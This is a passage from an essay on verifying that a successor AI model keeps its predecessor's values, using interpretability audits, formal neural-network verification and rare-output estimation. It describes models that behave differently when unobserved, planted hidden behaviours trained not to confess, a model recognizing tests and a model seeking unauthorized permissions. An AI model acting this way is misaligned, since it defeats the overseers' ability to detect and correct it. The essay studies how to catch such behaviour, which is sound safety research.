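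1. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock. It uses five circles at once, one for each of five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, the number a sits at a × k/113 turns from the top, and the network stores this position as a sine and a cosine.
2. It uses the trigonometric formulas for adding angles to find the position of a + b. A full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of the remainder.
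3. It gives each possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five values of k, and picks the answer with the highest score.

Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct and, because 113 is prime, is less than 1 when c is wrong. One circle doesn't separate the answers well, since with k = 14 alone an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. With five circles of equal weight, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5. We would know without testing any pairs that a network that did exactly this calculation would be right on all 12,769.

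Nanda and colleagues checked that the real network works this way by changing parts of it. Of the 512 neurons in its main processing layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single value of k. Replacing those neurons' output with the formula left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by only 3%. Removing the five key frequencies from the network's output reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others cut the loss by 70%. A memorized table should be spread over many frequencies, so the effect of removing frequencies is hard to explain if the network relies on one.

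The match is very good but not exact. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and it fits 79 neurons less well. To turn the explanation into a proof about the actual network, someone would still have to show that the remaining 5% never changes an answer.

The researchers also ran the network on every pair it had not trained on. This is good confirmation of their explanation, but it means nobody needed the explanation to find out what the network does. The network accepts only 113 numbers, so none of its inputs can be unanticipated, whereas a language model can be given unanticipated prompts and has far too many possible prompts to try them all. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits (groups of connected parts that do a job together).

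An understanding of how a predecessor works wouldn't automatically apply to its successor. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different circuit for the same addition task.

### Finding what changed between two models

Nobody has explained a whole language model in this way, but a developer comparing two related models may need to explain only the differences between them. Fine-tuning uses much less computation than pretraining, so it probably changes the model less.

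Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the pretrained version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with the version fine-tuned for chat. They used a crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder (the tool that found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o) to two models at once. The comparison has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer.
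2. Train the crosscoder to reconstruct both recordings from one short list of features, with about a hundred active at a time. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, meaning the pattern of activity it contributes there.
3. Compare the lengths of the two directions. If they are similar, the models share the feature. If the length is close to zero in the pretrained model, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.
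4. Read the texts that activate each chat-only feature most strongly, and name it.
5. Add chat-only features to the pretrained model's activations, pass the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measure how close the output comes to the chat model's own.

Many of the chat-only features were easy to interpret. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, and another was active when a user stated something false. A third had a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to questions about the model itself.

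The original version of the method, however, found many differences that didn't exist. It penalized the length of every direction, so if a feature was present but weak in the pretrained model, the crosscoder could shorten its direction in that model to zero, which made the feature look new. It could also represent a shared concept with one feature in the chat model and a different combination of features in the pretrained model. Most of the 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only had one of these faults. Minder and colleagues largely solved the problem by removing the penalty and instead allowing only the strongest features to be active.

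With the improved version, they ranked 3,176 features by how specific they seemed to be to the chat model. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' outputs over roughly the first nine words of an answer, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. So the top-ranked features do affect behavior, which no one could have learned from their names alone.

The method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, which matters a great deal for values. If a successor still has its predecessor's refusal feature, but the feature no longer activates when nobody checks, a list of new features might not show the change.

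### Traces of narrow training

An even simpler comparison is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues tried this on 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the differences over the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into words, and also added a scaled-up version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

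An AI investigator with these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, after at most five exchanges with each pair. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. One of the 33 models came from the subliminal learning experiments and had a preference for cats. The difference in its activations pointed to cats, and the investigator reached the right answer without asking the model any questions.

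This is the real counterpart of the −2 and −4 in situation 4. The change was visible on text that had nothing to do with cats, so nobody had to think of asking about them.

But the traces depend on narrow training. Minder and his colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model comes to represent a theme all the time because every training example shares it. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A successor's training is usually broad too, so the absence of a trace would be weak evidence that its values are unchanged.

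### An audit of models with planted behaviors

A harder test gave less encouraging results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

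| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus an intervention on the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked by generating varied inputs and reading the outputs. Tools for examining the model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference for models trained on example conversations. The investigator could also fail to use good clues that a tool found, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

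Two differences may explain why internal evidence helped a lot in the study of traces but little in *AuditBench*. Most of the 33 models in the study of traces had trained on invented documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on such documents were the easiest to audit. The study of traces also compared each model's activations with those of its original, while the internal tools in *AuditBench* examined each model on its own. A developer replacing a trusted system can compare the new system with the old one, at least if the two are closely related.

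Both studies were easier than a real succession in one respect. Every model had something planted in it, and the investigators knew to look for it. Neither study shows how often an investigator would report a hidden behavior in a model that had none.

### Names come from examples

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, but they have only looked at some inputs. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 study of BERT in which researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron. On another dataset, a different kind of sentence activated that neuron most.

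The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the same trouble with newer methods. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" could be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection to God. Linear probes, which measure whether a model's activations point in the direction associated with a concept, are only as reliable as the contexts researchers used to find that direction.

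So interpreting the network's features raises the same problem of untested cases. If a developer finds a feature that is active on every risky request in the tests and calls it "risky request", they are predicting that it will also be active in situation 8. The label "risky request that somebody checks" fits the test results equally well.

### What the explanation leaves out

In the Gemma comparison, adding all of the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap over the start of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behavior as the features did.

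An explanation of a model's mechanism can look excellent and still miss a rare case that matters, just as a low overall rate of disagreement can. Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing about interpretability in general, argue that a large model needs its complexity partly to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will tend to leave out those cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

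Their argument is stronger against a short summary of a whole model than against a narrow claim, such as that a model's information about whether it is being checked has no effect on its refusals. That claim can be stated in one line even for an enormous model, though verifying it may take a lot of work.

### Many explanations for one network

Even a small network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, each of which reproduced the network's behavior perfectly on its own. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps, such as "and" and "or", in about 536 consistent ways on average,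 for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found both, in 159 places altogether. When they repeated the experiments with layers of different sizes, the median number of circuit explanations grew from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several functions reduced the number of explanations, but no network had only one.

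Méloux and colleagues compare this with underdetermination in science. They discuss the practical reply that if an explanation lets people predict and control the network, it may not matter that other explanations do too. That seems right for XOR, because there are only four combinations of true and false, and all the explanations give the same output for each.

The reply fails when the explanations disagree about untested cases. This happens with the successor that calculates 3 × risky + 2 × unauthorized − 4 and subtracts 2 when nobody checks. A circuit with only the first calculation reproduces all six test results, so it is a perfect explanation by the usual standard, yet it wrongly predicts a refusal in situation 8. A stricter standard, which Méloux and colleagues also discuss, requires researchers to show that the parts they left out have no effect. Applying it here would reveal the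 extra term.

Researchers often test an explanation of how a network works by swapping activations. They run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly hold some intermediate result with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. This requires a map from patterns of activation to steps of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

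The demonstration used language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is Anna. With a flexible enough map, the random models matched an algorithm for solving the task in 100% of the swaps, so the match came from the map rather than from anything in the models.

The result no longer holds if researchers allow only linear maps, which do little more than rotate and stretch the activations. Like the limit on a polynomial's degree, this restriction makes a finite number of tests informative. But the network also has to encode the relevant concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts in more complicated ways.

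The choice of description can also hide a simple mechanism. Researchers had found a messy pattern involving every frequency in networks trained to multiply and take the remainder, which suggested that multiplication needed a less interpretable algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. With a suitable tool, the pattern is simple and shows that the network turns multiplication into addition. For example, when successive powers of 3 are divided by 7, the remainders are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. We can multiply 2 by 4 by adding their places in that list, 2 + 4 = 6. The sixth entry is 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

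### Does underdetermination return in full?

Arvan argues that tests can't distinguish aligned functions from misaligned ones, and he thinks research on a model's internal workings faces the same problem. The difficulties with names and rival explanations partly support him, but he overlooks an important difference between a model's test record and its weights.

Two systems that would act differently in situation 8 can have identical test records, but if they run on the same software, their weights must differ. The weights determine the successor's response to every prompt, so a developer who has them already has enough information to settle the question. The developer still lacks a practical way to work out the answer for all prompts at once. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, although nobody has been able to work it out.

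The problem is still hard, but better methods of analysis could solve it, whereas no method could get the answer from the six matches alone.

A developer can also use interventions to create internal states that no test produced. If the successor has a feature for "somebody is checking", the developer can run situation 6 with that feature switched off and see whether the successor still refuses. This approximates situation 8 without the need to stage it. The result could mislead if the successor represents checking in several places, or if the edited activations are unlike those that a real unchecked request would cause.

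Even a developer who doesn't suspect that checking matters could have a program switch on every known feature, one at a time, during a request that the successor should refuse, and list the features that stop the refusal. This could reveal a condition that no one had thought of, if that condition corresponds to a single feature. Testing combinations is much harder, because the 2.1 million features in the GPT-4o study form about 2.2 trillion pairs, and the message board in OpenAI's July exercises may have involved many features at once.

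Interventions can also correct conclusions drawn from a feature's name. Astral Codex Ten describes Anthropic's study of cases in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to gain permissions it should not have had. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time, and when the researchers blocked them, the model became more aggressive. It had apparently been using them to recognize what it should avoid, so someone who had only read the labels would have wrongly blamed the features for the behavior.

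### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for reading a language model's internal states. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model is likely to produce, immediately or later, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. The lens turns the activations at any moment into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it ever produces them.

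These words seem to contribute to the model's reasoning. When researchers suppress them, the model can still write fluently and do much automatic inference, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the words with the thoughts a person can report, as opposed to the brain activity that controls breathing and posture.

Several findings bear on hidden changes in values. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes showed that the model had recognized a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model could show harmful tendencies it had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens gave "secretly" and "trick". The researchers also compared a trained assistant with its pretrained version. After training, reactions such as concern about safety appeared while the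 model was still reading the user's message.

If the lens produced "trick" from a successor's activations on ordinary tests but not from its predecessor's, the developer would have a good reason to delay the successor's release, even if every answer matched. Finding no such difference would be much weaker evidence that the values are unchanged. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and most of the model's features lie outside what it can read. A habit of complying when nobody checks might work automatically, without involving any of those concepts. The developer would also need to run a prompt that puts the successor in a situation like the message board, because the lens reads activations only on prompts that somebody has run.

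Anthropic's researchers also used the lens to change behavior. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same contexts when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This is good evidence that the representations affect behavior, but it doesn't show that they control behavior everywhere.

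### What to expect from interpretability

Some people in the field hope for much more. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" in five to ten years. With a scan that reliably showed what a model values, researchers could come close to verifying that a successor had kept its predecessor's values.

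Hendrycks and Hiscott do not expect this. They say that more than a decade of work on internal mechanisms has produced roughly no practical returns, and that Google DeepMind gave its work on sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. In a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months finding the parts responsible for one task, and those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and control broad patterns of activity without tracing individual circuits.

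Their verdict on the returns now looks too harsh. The studies of activation differences and the J-lens both came later, and developers use internal evidence in real safety assessments. But these successes come mostly from methods that detect broad patterns, and none of them fully explains why a language model refuses, so they do little to support the hope of verification.

A more modest view is that internal evidence is useful alongside other evidence. Astral Codex Ten describes a field that has stopped looking for one technique that explains everything and now uses several imperfect ones. Anthropic used a probe to estimate how often Mythos recognized that it was being tested, and got figures between 8% and 17%. It then suppressed the concept of being tested, which modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior. Nobody could tell how much of this recognition the suppression had removed, so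 Anthropic also made its tests less obvious.

On this view, the value of an internal examination depends on how often it finds a real problem and how often it raises a false alarm. The developer discussed earlier put the odds at five to one that the successor agrees with its predecessor everywhere, rather than only until some condition C is met. Suppose an examination detects such a condition 60% of the time and wrongly reports one 10% of the time when there is none. The chance of a clean result is then 90% if the successor agrees everywhere and 40% if it doesn't, so a clean result is 2.25 times as likely in the first case. It raises the odds to about eleven to one, and the developer's confidence from 83% to 92%.

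Those two rates are invented, and the audits so far don't provide real ones. To measure them, developers would have to give examiners many models, some with a planted condition and some without, without revealing which were which. They would also have to plant conditions that the examiners' usual prompts would never produce.

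## Can a guarantee be computed from the weights?

An examiner who looks inside a network for hidden conditions will miss some of them. If a developer could instead prove from the weights that the successor refuses every risky request from an unauthorized user, whether or not anybody checks, nobody would have to think of situation 8 beforehand. Engineers already have proofs of this kind for some systems that no one could test completely.

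### A division circuit

A circuit that divides one 64-bit whole number by another has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs. A million copies of the circuit, each testing a billion pairs a second, would need more than 10 million billion years to try them all.

An engineer can still prove that the circuit is right, because the circuit repeats one simple step 64 times. It does long division in binary, keeping a quotient q and a remainder r that both start at 0. At each step it reads the next digit of the number it is dividing, doubles r and adds the digit. If r is now at least the divisor d, it subtracts d from r and writes 1 as the next digit of q. Otherwise it writes 0.

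Let P be the part of the number read so far. The engineer shows that if P = q × d + r before a step, with r smaller than d, then the same holds after it. Reading a digit b turns P into 2P + b, which equals 2q × d + (2r + b). Because r is at most d − 1, the new remainder 2r + b is at most 2d − 1, so subtracting d at most once brings it below d. Both conditions hold at the start, when P, q and r are all 0, so they also hold after 64 steps, and q is then the correct quotient. The proof doesn't depend on particular numbers, so it also covers pairs that no tester would think to try.

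Intel's Pentium processor had no such proof, and in 1994 it turned out to get some divisions wrong. It divided using a table with missing entries, so dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that only one random division in nine billion would go wrong, so a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. The recall cost Intel about $475 million, and the company then turned to formal verification, or mathematically proving that a design meets its specification.

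A successor's weights are as definite as the diagram of a division circuit. But that circuit can be built from 64 copies of a step that a person understands, and the network wasn't built that way. "Good values" also has no definition as exact as that of a quotient.

### Bounding a network's outputs

Programs that prove facts about neural networks, called verifiers, usually consider a whole region of inputs at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main methods. The simplest is interval bound propagation. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take. If the final range contains only acceptable outputs, the property holds for every input in the region.

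The successor described earlier refuses when 3 × risky + 2 × unauthorized − 2 × unchecked − 4 is above zero. If the verifier sets the first two features to 1 and lets "unchecked" range from 0 to 1, the total ranges from −1 to 1. The verifier therefore can't prove that the successor always refuses, and "unchecked = 1" is a counterexample. The proof succeeds for the predecessor because its total doesn't depend on "unchecked" and is always 1. The developer doesn't need to suspect that checking matters, only to let that input vary.

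In a network with many layers, the calculated ranges can become much too wide. Suppose two inputs, x and y, each lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes x + y and another computes x − y, so each unit's value lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that keeps only these ranges will calculate a range of −4 to 4 for the sum of the two units. But the sum is 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. Better methods avoid this by tracking how each unit depends on the original inputs.

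Many networks also contain units, called ReLUs, that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the verifier has to approximate. If the approximation is too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem into two cases and try again. The verifiers that Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe are sound, meaning they never prove a false property, but those that don't split cases may return "unknown". Enough splitting can always settle the question, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

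### Bounding the difference between two networks

A developer who replaces one system with another can use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) explains why the verifier should bound this difference directly. Suppose one network computes 2.1x and the other 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Bounding the outputs separately gives −2.1 to 2.1 for the first and −2 to 2 for the second, which allows a difference of up to 4.1. But both networks receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1 in size.

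ReluDiff therefore goes through both networks together and bounds the difference at each pair of matching units. It can prove in under a second that a network is equivalent to an identical copy. Two leading verifiers of the time could not, though one ran for several hours.

In the main experiments, the second network was a copy of the first with its weights cut from 32 bits to 16. The table shows results for networks that recognize handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. Each proof covers every image in a region around one test image. Each row gives the total for 100 such regions, with a limit of 30 minutes per region.

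| Hidden units | Permitted changes to the image | Regions proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | every pixel, by up to 3 of 255 gray levels | 100 | 29 seconds |
| 1,024 | every pixel, by up to 3 of 255 gray levels | 100 | 78 seconds |
| 4,096 | every pixel, by up to 3 of 255 gray levels | 22 | 39 hours |
| 4,096 | three pixels, by any amount | 100 | 5 minutes |

ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 properties in its benchmarks, while no other tool proved more than 413. But those benchmarks tested the effect of rounding a network's weights, which is a much smaller change than training a successor.

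Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, studied larger changes. They compared networks with pruned versions, which had some connections removed to save computation and were sometimes trained further. On small networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions, their tool VeryDiff proved in 150 cases that the two networks' outputs stayed within a set tolerance of each other. In 153 cases, about half of those it settled, it found an input for which they differed by more.

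According to Teuber and colleagues, it is typically impossible to prove that two classifiers always choose the same answer over a large part of the input space, because pruning always changes some answers. They proposed a weaker property, that the new network must choose the same answer wherever the old one is sufficiently confident. On networks that classify jets of particles at the physics laboratory CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier. Each property covered a region defined by the normal spread of the inputs, rather than a small neighborhood of a single example.

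Other researchers have applied similar methods to a single network given two slightly different inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that similar inputs anywhere in a region lead to similar outputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) builds on the method behind VeryDiff for the same purpose. A developer could use such a proof to show that a request gets the same answer whether or not anybody checks. The six matches would then also settle situations 7 and 8.

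### The present limit of scale

An annual competition is a good indication of what verifiers can handle. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The benchmark for image transformers, which are closer in design to language models, uses two networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Each problem allows every pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range, and verifiers have 100 seconds to solve it.

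One text benchmark uses networks with 128 hidden units to sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier then has to prove that the small network correctly classifies every list in a region, so the proof doesn't cover the language model.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Of the 13 tools in the competition, eight gave at least one result that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. An early prototype had 955 such results and the winning tool had one. Many proofs also leave a gap by assuming exact arithmetic, even though computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that analyze the program as it runs, and found that networks with 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what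 they could handle.

Methods for larger models guarantee less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a mechanism from one input to a limited neighborhood around that input, in models the size of GPT-2. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies extracted parts of transformers, but claims no formal guarantee for all inputs of a real language model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks that two pieces of software run the same model correctly, which doesn't help when the models themselves differ.

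*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to addressing succession. Its method lets a company prove, without revealing the weights, that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted one only in permitted ways, such as changes to a few weights. But a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behavior. The successor in the scoring example differs from its predecessor in a single weight, and it complies in situation 8.

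### Which differences are harmless?

If verifiers could handle language models, they could check whether a successor gives the same outputs as its predecessor without a formal definition of good values, which nobody has. Teuber and colleagues similarly point out that, for networks in general, equivalence is easier to specify than correct behavior. A proof of full equivalence would rule out value drift in every situation within the region it covers, including ones nobody had thought of.

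Companies replace models because they want different outputs, so a proof that a successor always answers exactly as its predecessor did would show that the upgrade had failed. Someone therefore has to specify which differences are harmless, and that requires some of the judgments about values that the comparison seemed to avoid.

Keeping two systems' outputs within a numerical tolerance of each other doesn't guarantee that they make the same choices. In the scoring example, the two systems' totals never differ by more than 2, but a difference that small turns a refusal into compliance in situation 8. Teuber and colleagues also found networks whose outputs stayed within the tolerance but whose chosen answers differed.

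A rule based on confidence looks more promising. For example, the successor might have to refuse whenever the predecessor would refuse with at least 99% probability. This would leave it free to write better code or give clearer explanations. But the verifier would need an exact definition of a refusal, and a refusal can be worded in countless ways. If another AI model decides what counts as one, the proof also depends on that model's judgment.

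The rule would also preserve the predecessor's mistakes. If the predecessor confidently refuses harmless questions about medicine, the successor has to refuse them too, unless somebody writes an exception. And if the predecessor might have wrongly complied in a situation nobody anticipated, the rule requires nothing of the successor there.

### Agarwal's trilemma

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that even a formal definition of alignment would not make a complete guarantee possible. According to the paper, a procedure that reads a system and certifies it as aligned or not can be any two of sound, general and tractable, but never all three. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A general procedure covers all possible inputs and certifies every aligned system. A tractable procedure has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed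 power of the system's size.

| Properties kept | Property given up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| soundness and generality | tractability | an exhaustive check of every case inside the network, which may take exponential time |
| soundness and tractability | generality | a proof that covers only inputs within fixed limits |
| generality and tractability | soundness | a score from a model trained to predict human approval |

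She argues that a system's outputs don't show what it is aiming at. Her first theorem is that two systems can give the same output on every possible input and still differ in alignment. If this is true, even proving that an AI and its successor always give the same outputs would not rule out value drift.

The evidence she cites does not support the theorem. Most of it concerns systems that match only on training or test data, not on every input. For example, the video game agent that learned to go right can give different outputs from an agent that seeks the coin when the coin is somewhere else.

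Agarwal also cites work showing that networks can reach the same outputs by different internal steps. Two such networks could match on every input, but then they would also act alike in every unfamiliar situation, because a situation can affect a network only through its inputs. Their internal differences might matter if someone trained both further, since the networks might then change in different ways. But if values are dispositions, two networks that match on every input have the same values now.

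A more serious problem is that the combined theorem, as stated, doesn't apply to anything, because two of its conditions contradict each other. One is that alignment depends only on which outputs a system gives for which inputs. The other is that two systems with identical outputs for all inputs can differ in alignment.

The argument from limited evidence also fails against verifiers that read the weights, though the separate arguments could still be correct. Agarwal reasons that a fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, so two systems could agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. Interval bound propagation is fast, and its conclusions cover infinitely many inputs at once, but it sometimes returns "unknown". That counts as a failure under her definition of generality, because some aligned systems get no certificate. A developer with one successor to release needs only a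 proof about that successor, not a procedure that works for every aligned system.

Her argument from computational difficulty is sound for the procedures she defines. It relies on the known hardness of verifying ReLU networks and, for more powerful systems, on Rice's theorem (1953).

### What Rice's theorem forbids

According to Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behavior has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.

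Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a certain file. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P without access to the file and then deletes the file. The second program deletes the file if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

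The theorem still allows proofs that particular programs behave well. The division circuit has such a proof, and a program whose only instruction is "refuse" obviously always refuses. A checker can avoid the theorem's limit by returning "unknown" when it can't settle a case. Developers could then release only systems that the checker approves.

The theorem also assumes programs that can use unlimited memory. A language model has finitely many possible prompts, so the question is decidable in principle by trying them all, even though there are too many to try in practice. Agarwal relies on results about idealized transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited room to reason. An agent that can save unlimited notes is closer to that ideal.

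### Using explanations to shorten proofs

There are too many prompts to try them all, so a proof about a language model would need a shortcut like the repeated step in the division circuit. A good explanation of how the network works might provide one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on very small transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a list.

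Suppose a network is meant to output the largest of four whole numbers, each between 0 and 63. Checking every list would require 64^4 = 16,777,216 runs. Researchers might believe that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. In an ideal case, they could check the attention step by comparing the attention given to each pair of numbers, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, and the copying step with 64 more checks. If all the checks succeed by a wide enough margin, the network is right on every list.

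*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a lower limit on the network's accuracy. A wrong explanation can make this guarantee weak but not false. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that understanding the mechanism makes proofs shorter, and that a higher lower limit can indicate a more faithful explanation. This would help with the problem of rival explanations, because an explanation that omits the successor's extra −2 could not support a proof of refusal in situation 8.

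However, Gross and colleagues could not shorten every part of the proof, and they identified a general obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. Explanations never account for all of a network's weights, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way, even if they are just noise. For example, 100 unexplained terms of size 0.01 could add up to 1, but if their signs are random, their sum is usually around 0.1. This overestimate grows with each layer, and the experiments used only one-layer networks. They suggest that researchers might do better to replace worst-case proofs with calculations of the typical case.

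### Estimating rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has pursued this less demanding goal. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how to estimate the probability of an output that is too rare to appear in a sample. A sample of a million prompts can't distinguish an output with a probability of 10^−10 from one with a probability of 10^−20, because both will almost certainly never appear in it.

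Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method for estimating how often a particular token would be a small transformer's top choice for the next word.

In importance sampling, researchers search for prompts that lead to the rare output, draw them more often than they would normally occur, and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a prompt type has a probability of one in 100 million, and the researchers draw it one time in 100. They then weight each occurrence by one millionth. In 10,000 draws they would see it about 100 times, which after weighting gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million.

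Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output from numbers inside the network. Suppose the output occurs only when some internal score exceeds 6, and the scores in a sample follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimated probability is then about one in a billion, even though a sample of a million would almost certainly contain no score that high. The estimate could be badly wrong if the true distribution has a different shape at its extremes.

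Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. That result offers limited reassurance here because importance sampling depends on finding prompts that produce the rare output. If the output occurs only after a long password and the search never comes near it, the estimate will be much too low. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such a prompt, but so far it has been less accurate.

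Later work has continued in the first direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 and breaks each into a series of larger ones that are easier to estimate. For instance, a method might find the tenth of prompts that come closest to producing the output, then the tenth of similar prompts that come closer still. Eight such steps reach a probability of 10^−8, and each needs only an ordinary sample. The paper also proposes a way to score these estimates, since an estimate can hide a real failure if it is too low or raise a false alarm if it is too high.

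Each of these estimates assumes a particular distribution of inputs, which somebody has to choose. If the distribution contains only risky requests that a person checks, the estimated probability of a wrong answer in situation 8 will be zero for every successor, faithful or not. In the formula (1 − e)(3/n) + e, a good estimate could replace 3/n with something much smaller, but it would not change e, the share of deployment outside the tested distribution.

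Very small estimates provide some protection when the distribution shifts. If the probability of a bad output is one in a billion under the chosen distribution, and no prompt is more than 1,000 times as likely in deployment, then the probability in deployment is at most one in a million. Even a distribution that gives every possible prompt some chance would give almost all of them a minuscule chance, because there are so many. If one of those prompts became common in deployment, the developer would need an estimate even smaller than that chance to rule out a bad answer to it.

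### Designing the guarantee in

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems so that a proof is possible, instead of trying to analyze a huge network afterwards. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

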